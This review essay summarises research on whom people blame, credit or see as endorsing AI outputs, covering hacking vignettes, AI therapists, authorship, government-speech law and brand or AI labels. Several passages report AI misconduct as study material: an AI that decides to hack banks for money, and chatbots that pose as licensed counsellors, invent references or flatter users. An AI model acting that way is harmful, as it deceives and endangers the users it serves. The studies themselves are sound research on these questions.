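Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had never run the tests. Participants rated the developer at around 80 for causing the losses in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, mainly where the user hadn't asked for a crime, but hardly changed the ratings of the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge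 the other humans.

Their last experiment makes this explanation doubtful. It added no humans, but split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a second program that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen the hacking, the user's blame rating fell from 50 to 28 and her causal rating from 51 to 25. People may have given the user lower ratings because they had more parties to rate, even though the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. Differences between the samples may also explain some of the drop, since participants in the later experiments were on average about eight years older than those whose ratings appear in the table. Nobody assigned people at random to the shorter or longer list of parties, which would have shown whether the length of the list lowered the user's ratings.

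The developer's rating was also high because participants read that the company had been reckless or careless. Chatbot users rarely know what tests a developer ran, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would blame the developer without that information.

In a story about mental health care, people spread blame further from the person or machine that dealt with the victim. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a support service. The service was an AI therapist in half of the stories and a human answering a helpline in the other half. Participants answered questions such as "To what extent is the agent blameworthy of the outcome?" on a scale from 0 to 100 for the AI or human, the clinician who had recommended the service, and the person who had designed the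 AI or trained the human.

When an uncaring human had answered the call, participants blamed that person much more than the trainer or the clinician. When the AI was just as uncaring, they blamed the AI, its designer and the clinician about equally. We would expect this if people shift some blame from a machine to the humans who put it there. But each of the six versions of the story had about 50 participants, so the study could have missed moderate differences between the three parties.

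People's answers also depend on what the AI did wrong. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about manipulative chatbot replies. Each participant compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in 11 scenarios and said who was responsible for the manipulation. In one scenario, a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number. Twenty-two people held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two said nobody was. In another, the chatbot supplied academic references that seemed to be invented. Only 11 people held the company responsible, against 13 for the model and two for the user, so at least 11 people named the company in the first case but not in the second. When the chatbot flattered the user, six people held the user responsible.

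A fake licence looks like something a company designed or at least allowed, while invented references look like a fault in the software. One participant said of the references that "the model itself might have bias". Some participants thought a company's disclaimer left its responsibility in a "grey area". The interviews can't show how common these views are, since the sample was small and mostly young. They also can't separate the developer from the deployer, because the researchers put both in one category.

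### Credit falls more easily than blame

All of these studies were about something going wrong. When an AI produces something useful, people don't assign credit the same way they assign blame.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this in the UK, the US, China and Singapore in the summer of 2023, with a final sample of 1,802 people. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it online. The post is full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Some participants read that Robin had written the post without AI, some that a standard language model such as ChatGPT had written it, and some that a personalised model, with extra training on Robin's earlier writing, had written it. They rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

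In every group, Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. This was true even when Robin had used no AI, so AI use can't fully explain the difference. Earp and colleagues warn that 70 points of blame may not mean the same as 70 points of credit. It is safer to compare ratings on the same scale, with and without AI.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
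|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −19 | −4 | +11 | +13 |
| US | −25 | −7 | +5 | +3 |
| China | −12 | −7 | −3 | +2 |

People in all three countries gave Robin less credit for work done with a standard model than for work done without AI. They didn't clearly give Robin less blame, and in the UK they gave more. The other changes in blame were small enough to be due to chance, as were the losses of credit with a personalised model. Singapore is missing from the table because a programming error spoiled its no-AI group, but people there gave Robin 18 more points of credit with the personalised model than with the standard one.

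Participants' explanations suggest why. Some thought that Robin had contributed little effort or creativity when a standard model wrote a helpful post. With the personalised model, several pointed out that the text drew on Robin's own work. On blame, one American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Robin had barely read the post before publishing it, so participants could blame Robin for carelessness whichever model had written it. The result might well have been different if, in the story, Robin had checked every fact but missed an error.

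The experiment also doesn't show whether the credit Robin lost went to anyone else, because people rated only Robin. They may have given it to the model, its developer, or the writers whose work the model had learned from. Or they may have thought that no one deserves much credit for a post that took no effort.

People can give an AI system itself more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. Participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were responsible for what happened. When the driver avoided a crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher if it was switched on than if it was off. When the driver crashed, the AI's rating was 47 points higher if it was on. The driver's rating was lower with the AI on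 in both cases, by 43 and 28 points respectively.

The AI got much more credit than blame, whereas Robin got more blame than credit. Both results are consistent with people expecting the human to make the final decision. A warning system has done its job once it has warned the driver, and a driver who crashes anyway is mostly to blame. Likewise, Robin could have stopped the disinformation by reading it properly. The car study is about warnings, not generated text, so this comparison is only suggestive.

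Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning system that had no AI. Switching that system on had no clear effect on how responsible people thought it was. Yet participants described both this system and the AI as tools. Someone who calls an AI "just a tool" may therefore still hold it partly responsible, and a survey that asked only whether AI is a tool would miss this.

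### Who counts as the author

Blame for an AI's output depends partly on how much the AI decided, while credit for a creative work can depend on how much someone says the AI decided. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy*, made with an AI model, for $432,500. Christie's publicity said that the picture was "not the product of a human mind". A French art collective had chosen, printed and sold the image, apparently using code adapted from the work of Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received none of the money.

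Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described a similar process to people on Mechanical Turk. The story had four human roles: the crowd whose pictures trained the model, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, the artist who used it, and the curator who picked the final image. Some participants read that the artist used the AI as a tool, while others read that the AI was itself an artist that acted on its own. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

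People who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist more responsible and the human artist less. When they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the four human roles, they also assigned a larger share to the technologist and a smaller share to the artist. In this experiment, describing AI as humanlike moved responsibility from the person who used the software to the person who made it, rather than relieving all the humans of responsibility, as some critics of such descriptions had feared. The human artist still ranked first overall, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

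The two descriptions differed in content as well as wording, since the AI described as an artist also did more by itself. Readers who gave it more credit may have been responding to what it did rather than to the flattering language. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the two separately. Their results also concern responsibility and money, which people don't always assign to whoever they think made the picture. Someone could say that the AI painted it and still give the whole fee to the human artist.

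The same thing happens when people judge their own work. According to Camargo, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) found that people can feel little ownership of AI-generated text and still publicly declare themselves its author. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since politicians put their names to speeches that other people wrote, and most listeners know it. A signature can mean "I stand behind this" more than "I chose these words". Researchers who count signatures would be measuring endorsement or willingness to take responsibility, and might mistake it for a belief about authorship.

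Readers who see only the signature on a text can be misled about the person who signed it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each wrote short paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. An AI model then wrote another version from the person's own text, from their bullet points or just from a rating of how strongly they agreed. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

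Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and described the writers. With AI help, the same writers seemed more confident (by 8 points out of 100) and more politically extreme (by 4.5 points). They also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The effects were smaller but didn't disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

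Most of these readers would have been right to think the writers endorsed the text, since the writers had approved it. But they credited the writers with confidence and education that came partly from the model. Readers can therefore correctly identify whose opinion a text expresses and still misjudge that person. Many writers had said that they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they still preferred the AI text after being warned that it could. Since the readers didn't know about the AI, the experiment can't show what they would think of someone who admitted using it.

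### Which results depend on the answers offered

Very few people say that nobody is responsible. Only 3% did in YouGov's poll, and two of 34 did in the case of the fake counsellor. Respondents could give that answer in both studies, so its rarity isn't just a product of the questionnaire. People seem to want someone to answer for an AI's mistakes, even when they disagree about who.

Studies of hacked bank accounts, pictures and car warnings also found that people hold a user less responsible as the AI does more of the work, even though the studies used different scales and asked about different parties. The main exception is Robin, who got no less blame for publishing disinformation that an AI had written. Robin still decided to publish it, though, while the user in the hacking story didn't decide to hack anything. Researchers could test whether that explains the difference by changing one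 sentence of Robin's story so that the AI publishes the post without asking. If it does, people should blame Robin less.

The AI's own share of the blame varies much more. Results like YouGov's can't include it, because the reported answers are all people or companies. In the interviews about manipulative chatbots, the model was the most common answer in one scenario and a distant second in another. In the first run of the hacking story, people rated the AI on its own scale and gave it an average of 78 out of 100 for blame. As with the code assistant described earlier, some people who blamed the AI may have meant the developer, and would presumably have named the developer if the AI hadn't been on the list.

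Whether people must choose one party also makes a large difference. YouGov's 3% for customers may understate how many people think users share the blame for what an AI does. In the hacking story, users who hadn't asked for a crime still averaged about 50 points. The situations differ, since asking a shop's chatbot a question is more innocent than telling an AI to make money and leaving it to work out how. But if participants in the hacking story could have named only the party most to blame, many would have named the AI, and most of the blame they gave the user would have been missing from the results.

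The developer's share is the hardest to estimate. It was 26% when people had to choose between the developer and the company using the chatbot, and close to 80 points when a story described the developer's negligence. The BBC survey included developers among AI providers, and Shi and colleagues counted them together with deployers. In both polls and nearly all the experiments, the researchers supplied the list of parties, so we can't tell from the results how many people would have thought of the developer on their own.

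## Do people think that whoever carries a message endorses it?

Participants in the polls and experiments on AI mistakes said whom they blamed, not whether they thought anyone agreed with what the AI had said, so the results reveal little about endorsement. Researchers have measured perceived endorsement more directly in older settings where one party displays another's message, such as when a city accepts a donated statue. American judges have also had to decide how observers interpret such displays, and have mostly guessed.

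### Statues, licence plates and a billboard

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally stops a government from favouring one viewpoint over another when it regulates private speech. But a government can choose its own messages, so a city can urge people to recycle without also printing the case against it. Many lawsuits depend on whether a message is the government's. Since 2009 the Supreme Court has decided this partly by considering whether the public would think the government was speaking. That year it held that donated monuments in a city park are government speech. In 2015 it held the same, by five votes to four, about specialty licence plates that private groups design. In 2017 it held that registering a trademark doesn't make the trademark government speech, and called the opposite view "far-fetched". In all three cases the justices relied on their own sense of what people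 believe.

In *Public Perceptions of Government Speech*, Hemel and Ouellette (2018) tested these guesses on a nationally representative sample of 1,223 Americans. Each person read about a statue in a city park, a specialty licence plate, a registered trademark and a private billboard beside a public road, which was the control because the government had no part in it. The researchers randomly paired each item with a message, such as the Ten Commandments, a slogan for or against abortion rights, Abraham Lincoln or Mickey Mouse. In one version of the question, they asked whether placing the statue in the park indicated that the city government "endorses the monument's message". The four possible answers ran from "definitely not" (scored −1.5) to "definitely yes" (1.5), so an average above zero means people leaned towards yes.

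| Item | Average, main sample | Average, pilot sample (503 people on Mechanical Turk) |
|---|---|---|
| Statue in a city park | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Specialty licence plate | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Registered trademark | −0.03 | −0.51 |
| Private billboard | −0.32 | −0.91 |

The justices' votes put the three cases in the same order as the public's answers. The justices were unanimous that the monument was government speech and that the trademark wasn't, and they split over licence plates, as the public did. Their confidence about trademarks was less justified, since nearly half of the main sample thought that registering a trademark made its message the government's.

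That figure is a gross rate, though, and the billboard result shows how much noise it may contain. For the billboard to average −0.32, at least 9% of people must have attributed a private advertisement to the government, and the real share was probably much higher. Registering a trademark raised the average by 0.29 relative to the billboard, about half as much as putting a statue in a park did.

Some respondents also read that the government had to approve such items and had rejected some in the past. This raised the average by 0.15. Reading that private groups had donated the statues or designed the plates made no clear difference in the main sample. People seem to infer approval from the government's power to refuse a message, whoever composed it. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2015, when it noted that Texas had the final say over each plate.

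### Agreement, age and a single verb

At the end of the survey, Hemel and Ouellette asked people for their own views on the messages. Those who agreed with a message were somewhat more likely to attribute it to the government. For example, people with pro-choice views were more likely to see a pro-choice message as the government's.

This agreement bias was small. The average rose by about 0.03 for each extra point on the agreement scale, and the effect came mainly from people with strong feelings. Researchers can't randomly assign opinions, so something else about those who agreed may explain their answers. Agreement bias is plausible, but one survey doesn't establish it, especially since the effect didn't appear in the pilot sample.

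Hemel and Ouellette suggest that judges, like the survey's respondents, may let their opinion of a message affect whether they attribute it to the government. When appeals judges considered licence plates with a Confederate flag, every judge first appointed by a Democratic president called the plates government speech, and all but one of the ten Republican appointees called them private speech. But if politics explains those votes, judges would have attributed the flag to the government because they disliked it, whereas the survey's respondents attributed messages to the government when they liked them. Calling the plates government speech allowed the state to refuse them.

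The question's wording had a much clearer effect than agreement. Hemel and Ouellette randomly varied whether they asked people if they "associate" the message with the government, if the government "endorses" it, or if the item "conveys a message" on the government's behalf. In the main sample, average scores were 0.14 higher for "endorses" than for "associate", and 0.29 higher for "conveys". Changing the verb could therefore move the average as much as replacing a private billboard with a registered trademark. In the pilot, "endorses" and "conveys" scored about the same, so even the effect of the wording depended on who was answering.

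Age had an even larger effect. With other characteristics held equal, a 25-year-old scored about 0.5 higher than a 65-year-old, almost as much as the difference between the statue and the billboard. A survey with too many young respondents could easily suggest that people see endorsement where most of the public doesn't.

The results also offer some reassurance about circularity, the worry that court rulings create the beliefs later surveys measure. Most respondents said they didn't know how the Supreme Court had decided the three cases. Those who thought they knew were right about as often as if they had guessed.

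### Hateful posts beside an advertisement

Social media sites present a similar problem because they display other people's posts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, commissioned two survey experiments on how hateful posts affect people's opinions of the sites and their advertisers. CCIA had sued to block laws in Texas and Florida that would limit the sites' power to remove posts, and it presented the results as evidence against such "must-carry" laws. It therefore had an obvious interest in finding that hateful posts do damage.

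*Hate Speech & Digital Ads* (Pittaoulis, 2023) reports both experiments. The polling company Morning Consult ran the larger and better designed one, which had 2,235 respondents. Each respondent saw one mock Facebook, Instagram or Twitter post below an advertisement for the same oral care brand. The posts were cheerful, neutral or hateful. The hateful ones expressed support for the Ku Klux Klan or used hate groups' hashtags, but contained no slurs.

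| Effect that people reported | Cheerful post | Neutral post | Hateful post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the site less | 6% | 7% | 37% |
| Like the advertiser less | 3% | 3% | 20% |
| Less likely to buy from the advertiser | 6% | 5% | 23% |

The brand's net favourability (the share of people with a favourable opinion minus the share with an unfavourable one) fell 28 points, from 74 to 46, after people saw a hateful post, but only five points after they saw a neutral one.

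CCIA's press release on the Morning Consult survey (2023) describes the experiment as evidence of users' "attribution" of objectionable posts to sites and advertisers. But the published questions measure whether people like a company, not whether they think it approves of the post. Someone might like a toothpaste brand less because she thinks it supports the Klan, because it pays a site that hosts Klan supporters, or because the post spoiled the advertisement for her. Only the first reason involves a belief about endorsement, and it seems the least likely. The site lost more goodwill than the advertiser, perhaps because people thought the site could have removed the post.

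The direct questions may also have exaggerated the effect. Respondents had to say how "this type of post" made them feel about a company, which suggests that it should affect their opinion. Among people who saw a hateful post on Facebook, 35% said it made them like Facebook less. Yet 48% of all those who saw the hateful post had a favourable opinion of Facebook afterwards, compared with 50% of those who saw a cheerful post and 57% of those who saw a neutral one. On Instagram the gap was larger, with 36% favourable after a hateful post and 48% after a cheerful one.

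Another problem with using the results against must-carry laws is that the published questions contain no mention of a law forcing the site to display the post. Respondents were judging a site that apparently could have deleted it, and they might have been more forgiving of one that had no choice.

### What judges assume about hosts

The Supreme Court has assumed that people are less likely to confuse carrying a message with endorsing it. In *PruneYard* (1980), a shopping centre in California objected to a state rule that let people hand out pamphlets and collect signatures there. The Court thought visitors were unlikely to mistake the pamphleteers' views for the owner's, since the centre was open to everyone. It added that the owner could put up signs disowning the message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a federal law that cut their universities' funding if they kept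 out military recruiters. Student groups warned that students would think their schools endorsed the military's discrimination against gay people. The Court was confident that students could tell speech a school sponsors from speech it permits because the law requires it.

The law professor Eugene Volokh applies this reasoning to social media in *Compelled Hosting Isn't Rendered Unconstitutional by Mistaken Public Assumptions of Endorsement*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that once people know the law requires a site to host a post, they can't reasonably conclude that the site approves of it. If some people do so anyway, he argues, their mistake shouldn't make the law unconstitutional, because the site remains free to explain itself.

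Hemel and Ouellette's results partly support Volokh's claim about reasonable observers, though a survey can't settle that legal point. People were less likely to attribute a message to the government when they hadn't read that the government could reject it, which suggests that they consider whether a host is free to refuse. But Volokh's claim applies only to people who know the law, and most respondents didn't know what the Supreme Court had decided about monuments or licence plates. Without a prominent notice, many users probably wouldn't know about a must-carry law either.

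The Court treats some carriers of other people's messages as speakers rather than neutral hosts. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay, lesbian and bisexual group because spectators see each group as contributing to the parade's common theme. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned the Texas and Florida laws, the Court reasoned that social media companies express something of their own when they select and rank users' posts, even if they accept nearly every post. A company can therefore have views about what belongs in its feed without agreeing with any particular post.

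### Whose speech is an AI's output?

Legal scholars disagree about whether AI output has a speaker. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023, *Journal of Free Speech Law*) are inclined to think the First Amendment protects AI output. An AI program has no constitutional rights, but they argue that its creators' rights may protect what it produces. They put more weight on the rights of users, who may want to read the output or use it to say something themselves.

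Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that AI output is nobody's protected speech. Developers build these models to say almost anything, including things the developers have never thought about or would reject. If someone asks a model for its favourite number, it could give endless answers that its developers wouldn't choose. The answer isn't the user's speech either, since people usually ask a model for something they didn't already have in mind. Salib compares developers to parents, who aren't expressing themselves when their children speak. He still thinks the law should give some weight to people's interest in reading AI output, but less than it gives to speech, partly because he wants governments to be able to restrict dangerous outputs.

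In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbot characters, and his mother sued. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had pointed to similarities with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

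The free-speech group FIRE argued that the judge did not appreciate what her decision meant for free expression. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman found it odd that the company invoked its listeners' rights, because its own role was unclear if it didn't claim to be the publisher. The case settled in January 2026 (Branum, 2026, *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*), so it left the question open.

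All these arguments concern who has rights, and their conclusions may differ from what users believe. A court could allow a developer to defend a chatbot's poem as protected speech even if no reader thought the developer liked the poem. The Munich court treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement without assuming that anyone at Google believed it.

Branum discusses an idea closer to endorsement, in which someone "adopts" a model's words by knowingly presenting them as her own. A user who reads a generated post and publishes it has clearly done so. Branum's harder example is a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running for weeks. The agent then writes and posts an advertisement the volunteer never saw. He approved the goal but not the words. The company that trained the model is further removed, because it didn't choose the candidate either.

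### How a developer differs from a host

A host displays words that someone else wrote, so a shopper who decides that the owner of the shopping centre doesn't share a pamphleteer's views can still attribute them to the pamphleteer. A chatbot's answer has no such author. A reader who wonders whose opinion it expresses may attribute it to the developer because that is the only company she can think of, or decide that it is nobody's opinion.

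A developer also has more influence over the words than the owner of a shopping centre does. It trains the model to prefer some kinds of answers and refuse to give others, much as a city turns down some statues. If people reason about AI as they did about statues, telling them that a developer blocks certain answers should make them more likely to think it approves of the rest, so safety rules could make permitted answers look more official. This is only a prediction from a survey about governments, but an experiment could easily test it.

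On the other hand, a city council can look at a statue before accepting it, whereas normally nobody at the developer reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The same model may argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in another. Salib's comparison with parents reflects this lack of control but may be a poor guide to what people believe. Neighbours who hear a child repeat a political slogan may well suspect that the parents share the view, even though the child spoke for herself.

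The shop in the earlier example is a deployer. It didn't train its chatbot, but it chose to put one on its website and could take it down. It also profits when the chatbot says a heater is safe. A customer might therefore think the shop approves of the answer because it benefits from the answer, and have no opinion about the developer.

How much an answer suggests about the developer's views also depends on what the user asked. A speech in favour of the death penalty, written at a user's request, reveals little about anyone's views except perhaps the user's. A user who asks whether the death penalty is right and gets the answer "yes" has more reason to wonder whether the chatbot's developer agrees. Surveys should therefore show respondents the request as well as the answer.

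### How to ask about endorsement

The most direct test would show people a chatbot's answer to a moral or political question and ask whether its developer shares the opinion. "Does the company endorse this answer?" is too vague for the purpose. One person might say yes because she thinks an employee approved the wording, and another because she thinks the company built the chatbot to take that side. Separate questions would distinguish these beliefs:

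- "Do you think anyone at the company approved this answer before it appeared?"
- "Do you think the company agrees with the opinion in this answer?"
- "Do you think the company designed the chatbot to give this opinion?"

Someone who thinks the company tells its chatbot to say whatever pleases customers could reasonably answer no, no and yes. Only the first two questions measure endorsement, but the third gives people a separate place to record a belief about design. The question about agreement also needs separate options for "the company has no opinion on this" and "I don't know".

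"Associate" is a bad verb for these questions because most people who know that OpenAI makes ChatGPT will associate its answers with OpenAI, whatever they think OpenAI believes. Asking how an answer makes people feel about the company would have the same problem as the CCIA survey.

Researchers also need to allow for agreement bias, which can distort a survey that shows only one side of an issue. Suppose 40% of people who agree with an answer think the developer shares its opinion, compared with 30% of people who disagree. If 80% of the sample supports a policy, 38% of respondents (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30) would think the developer shares the opinion in an answer favouring the policy. For an answer opposing it, the figure would be 32% (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30). The developer would seem to favour the popular side by six points, even though the agreement bias was the same for both answers.

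Showing each answer to a random half of the sample would reveal the gap. To find out whether agreement bias explains it, the researchers would also need to know respondents' own views on the policy. They could ask in a separate survey a week or two earlier, so that respondents wouldn't have just stated their own opinion when asked to guess the company's.

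## Do brand names, watermarks and AI labels change whom people take to be the source?

Survey respondents need a company in mind before they can say whether it agrees with a chatbot's answer. Which company they think of depends partly on what they see on the screen. Brand names, watermarks and AI labels are all attribution cues, meaning visible features that may change whom people name as the source, but they convey different information.

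| Cue | What it claims | A conclusion it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Brand name or logo beside an answer | Whose product this is | Someone at the company checked the answer |
| Brand watermark on an image | Who owns or licensed the content | The brand's owner approved this particular image |
| AI label or provenance mark | How someone made the content | The content is false, or a machine did all the work |

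The problem in the second row arose in the Getty case. No published experiment seems to have tested how ordinary viewers interpret a brand's watermark on a generated image.

Some watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, hide a signal in a generated image that software can detect but people can't see. The signal can't change anyone's beliefs until an app checks for it and displays the result. The same is true of Content Credentials, the signed records of a file's history that travel with it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) points out that a screenshot doesn't keep these records. To test how an invisible watermark affects beliefs, researchers therefore have to show people a notice about it, and the result will depend on the notice's wording.

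A visible watermark can also serve as an AI label. One magazine creator whom LeeYouk interviewed suggested putting a large, faint watermark over a generated picture of war to catch viewers' attention. It might look much like Getty's banner, but it would mark the picture as AI-generated rather than identify a brand.

### Changing the company's name

Very few experiments have kept an AI's answers the same and changed only the company named beside them. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came close. They introduced 403 American adults to a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. They invented both names, and every participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over three rounds, the chatbot argued against the participant's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people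 stupid.

Before the conversation, participants thought the two chatbots equally competent but rated the Chinese one about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on honesty and good intentions. Participants then moved an average of about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100, but the company's nationality made no detectable difference to the size of the shift. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of about five points, or half the average shift, but not a much smaller one.

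A smaller difference could still be important. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. Others read a stronger warning that also covered the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party.

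People who read no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the milder warning moved 0.93 points, and those who read the stronger one moved 0.86, 28% less than people who read no warning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a 28% reduction would have been about three points, which was too small for the experiment to rule out. A Chinese brand name might therefore weaken persuasion as much as a warning about political bias does, although their data favoured no effect.

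Adding Altman to the warning made no clear difference, since the gap between 0.93 and 0.86 is well within sampling error. People evidently reacted to the claim that the model was biased against them. The experiment doesn't show that they also cared about the politics of the developer's CEO. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked whether ChatGPT leaned left or right, which is closer to measuring attribution than most studies get, but they didn't ask whether OpenAI agreed with what ChatGPT said.

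In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg compared a famous AI brand with an unbranded, specialised AI. They showed 1,502 American adults health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice's average credibility rating was 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance.

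The ChatGPT name may still have had an effect. The two AI sources differed in both fame and medical training, so ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of specialisation, as Landrum and colleagues suggest. Describing the same "AI nurse" as a product of OpenAI, a hospital or an unknown company would have separated the effect of fame from that of medical training.

Some evidence suggests that fame alone makes people trust an assistant. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. For Gemini, Google's assistant, the figure was 60%. These people can't have based their rankings on their own experience of the assistant's answers. But a place in the top three means little if someone has heard of only four assistants, and the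 survey can't show whether people were thinking of the assistant's name, its maker or what their friends had told them.

### A publisher's name beneath the answer

An AI answer that cites a newspaper carries the newspaper's brand as well as the AI's. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which have an interest in showing that their brands help. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% among those who neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it.

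Reeves concludes that citing a trusted publisher makes people trust the AI more. That may well be true, but some people are more trusting than others and would rate both the newspaper and the answer highly. To find out how much the publisher's name adds, researchers would have to show everyone the same answer and randomly vary the outlet it cites. Publishers would have reason to welcome this experiment, because some people also hold a cited outlet responsible for an AI's mistakes.

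In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations. Those who hovered over the citations to check them trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

A company's name can also lend authority to a text the company didn't write. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) added AI-generated credibility scores to political news. The scores influenced 1,000 people's judgments of the news more than likes and shares did. Presumably nobody thought the AI had written the stories, so its influence must have come from its apparent authority as a judge of them.

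Brand cues and AI labels often change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 people, one group read generated answers and was told that AI had created them. Another group read generated answers in the format of Google's featured snippets, the boxes that appear above ordinary search results, and was told that AI had not created them. If the second group trusted the answers more, the reason could be Google's familiar format or the statement that AI had not created them.

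### Assistants inside other companies' products

When a company builds an assistant into its own app, the company's brand is usually the most prominent. Seymour and colleagues describe how a few models are "rebadged" in many apps, so that users lose track of where a model came from. They suspect that people who learn languages on Duolingo neither know nor care which model the app uses.

The study's Copilot users had strong beliefs about how the assistant worked, but these were more about its sources than its maker. Many thought that rewording a question would change the answer. Many also thought that repeating the same question later would produce the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. People might think of a search engine in roughly this way, and this view gives the developer's choices little role in shaping the answer. To verify something, participants often turned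 to the same websites that Copilot had used.

All 20 participants used the same version of Copilot, so the study can't show whether a line such as "Powered by OpenAI" would have changed whom they named. There appear to be no experiments on that question. Such a line would be an easy way to tell users about the developer, but it might also lead them to think that OpenAI had approved how Microsoft used its model.

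### Does an AI label lower trust?

Researchers have studied AI labels much more than brands. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments that Schilke and Reimann ran with more than 3,000 people in total. People trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even if they had already suspected it. The data supported the explanation that using AI made the person's conduct seem less legitimate. Others who cite the work add that trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and fell less among people who liked AI.

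These experiments measured trust in the person or organisation that admitted using AI. The loss of trust doesn't show that people now regard the AI as the author. If they think less of a colleague for using AI to write a report, they presumably still see the report as hers, since otherwise they would have less reason to hold using AI against her.

The apparent effect of a label also depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments shown under different source labels, and some of the comments contained faulty reasoning. These are the results for the 415 people who correctly identified the label they had seen.

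| Label | Average trust rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 |
| Human + AI | 3.34 |
| AI + Human | 2.98 |
| AI | 2.88 |
| No label | 2.71 |

People trusted comments labelled "AI" much less than those labelled "Human". But they trusted unlabelled comments no more than the AI ones, which suggests that the "Human" label raised trust. Without the unlabelled comments, the "AI" label would have seemed to lower it. Landrum and colleagues' nurse experiment had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether the two AI names lowered the advice's credibility or the nurse's name raised it.

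AI disclosure lowers ratings in some studies that start with an unlabelled text. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read unlabelled AI-written texts, such as an apology letter, a diary entry and an encyclopaedia article, and rate the author of each. The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again.

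After the disclosure, readers generally found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drop was steepest for social and personal writing, and readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving. However, asking the same questions before and after the disclosure hints to readers that their answers should change. Readers who were told that AI wrote 0% of the text provide only a partial check on this effect, because that disclosure is much like a "Human" label.

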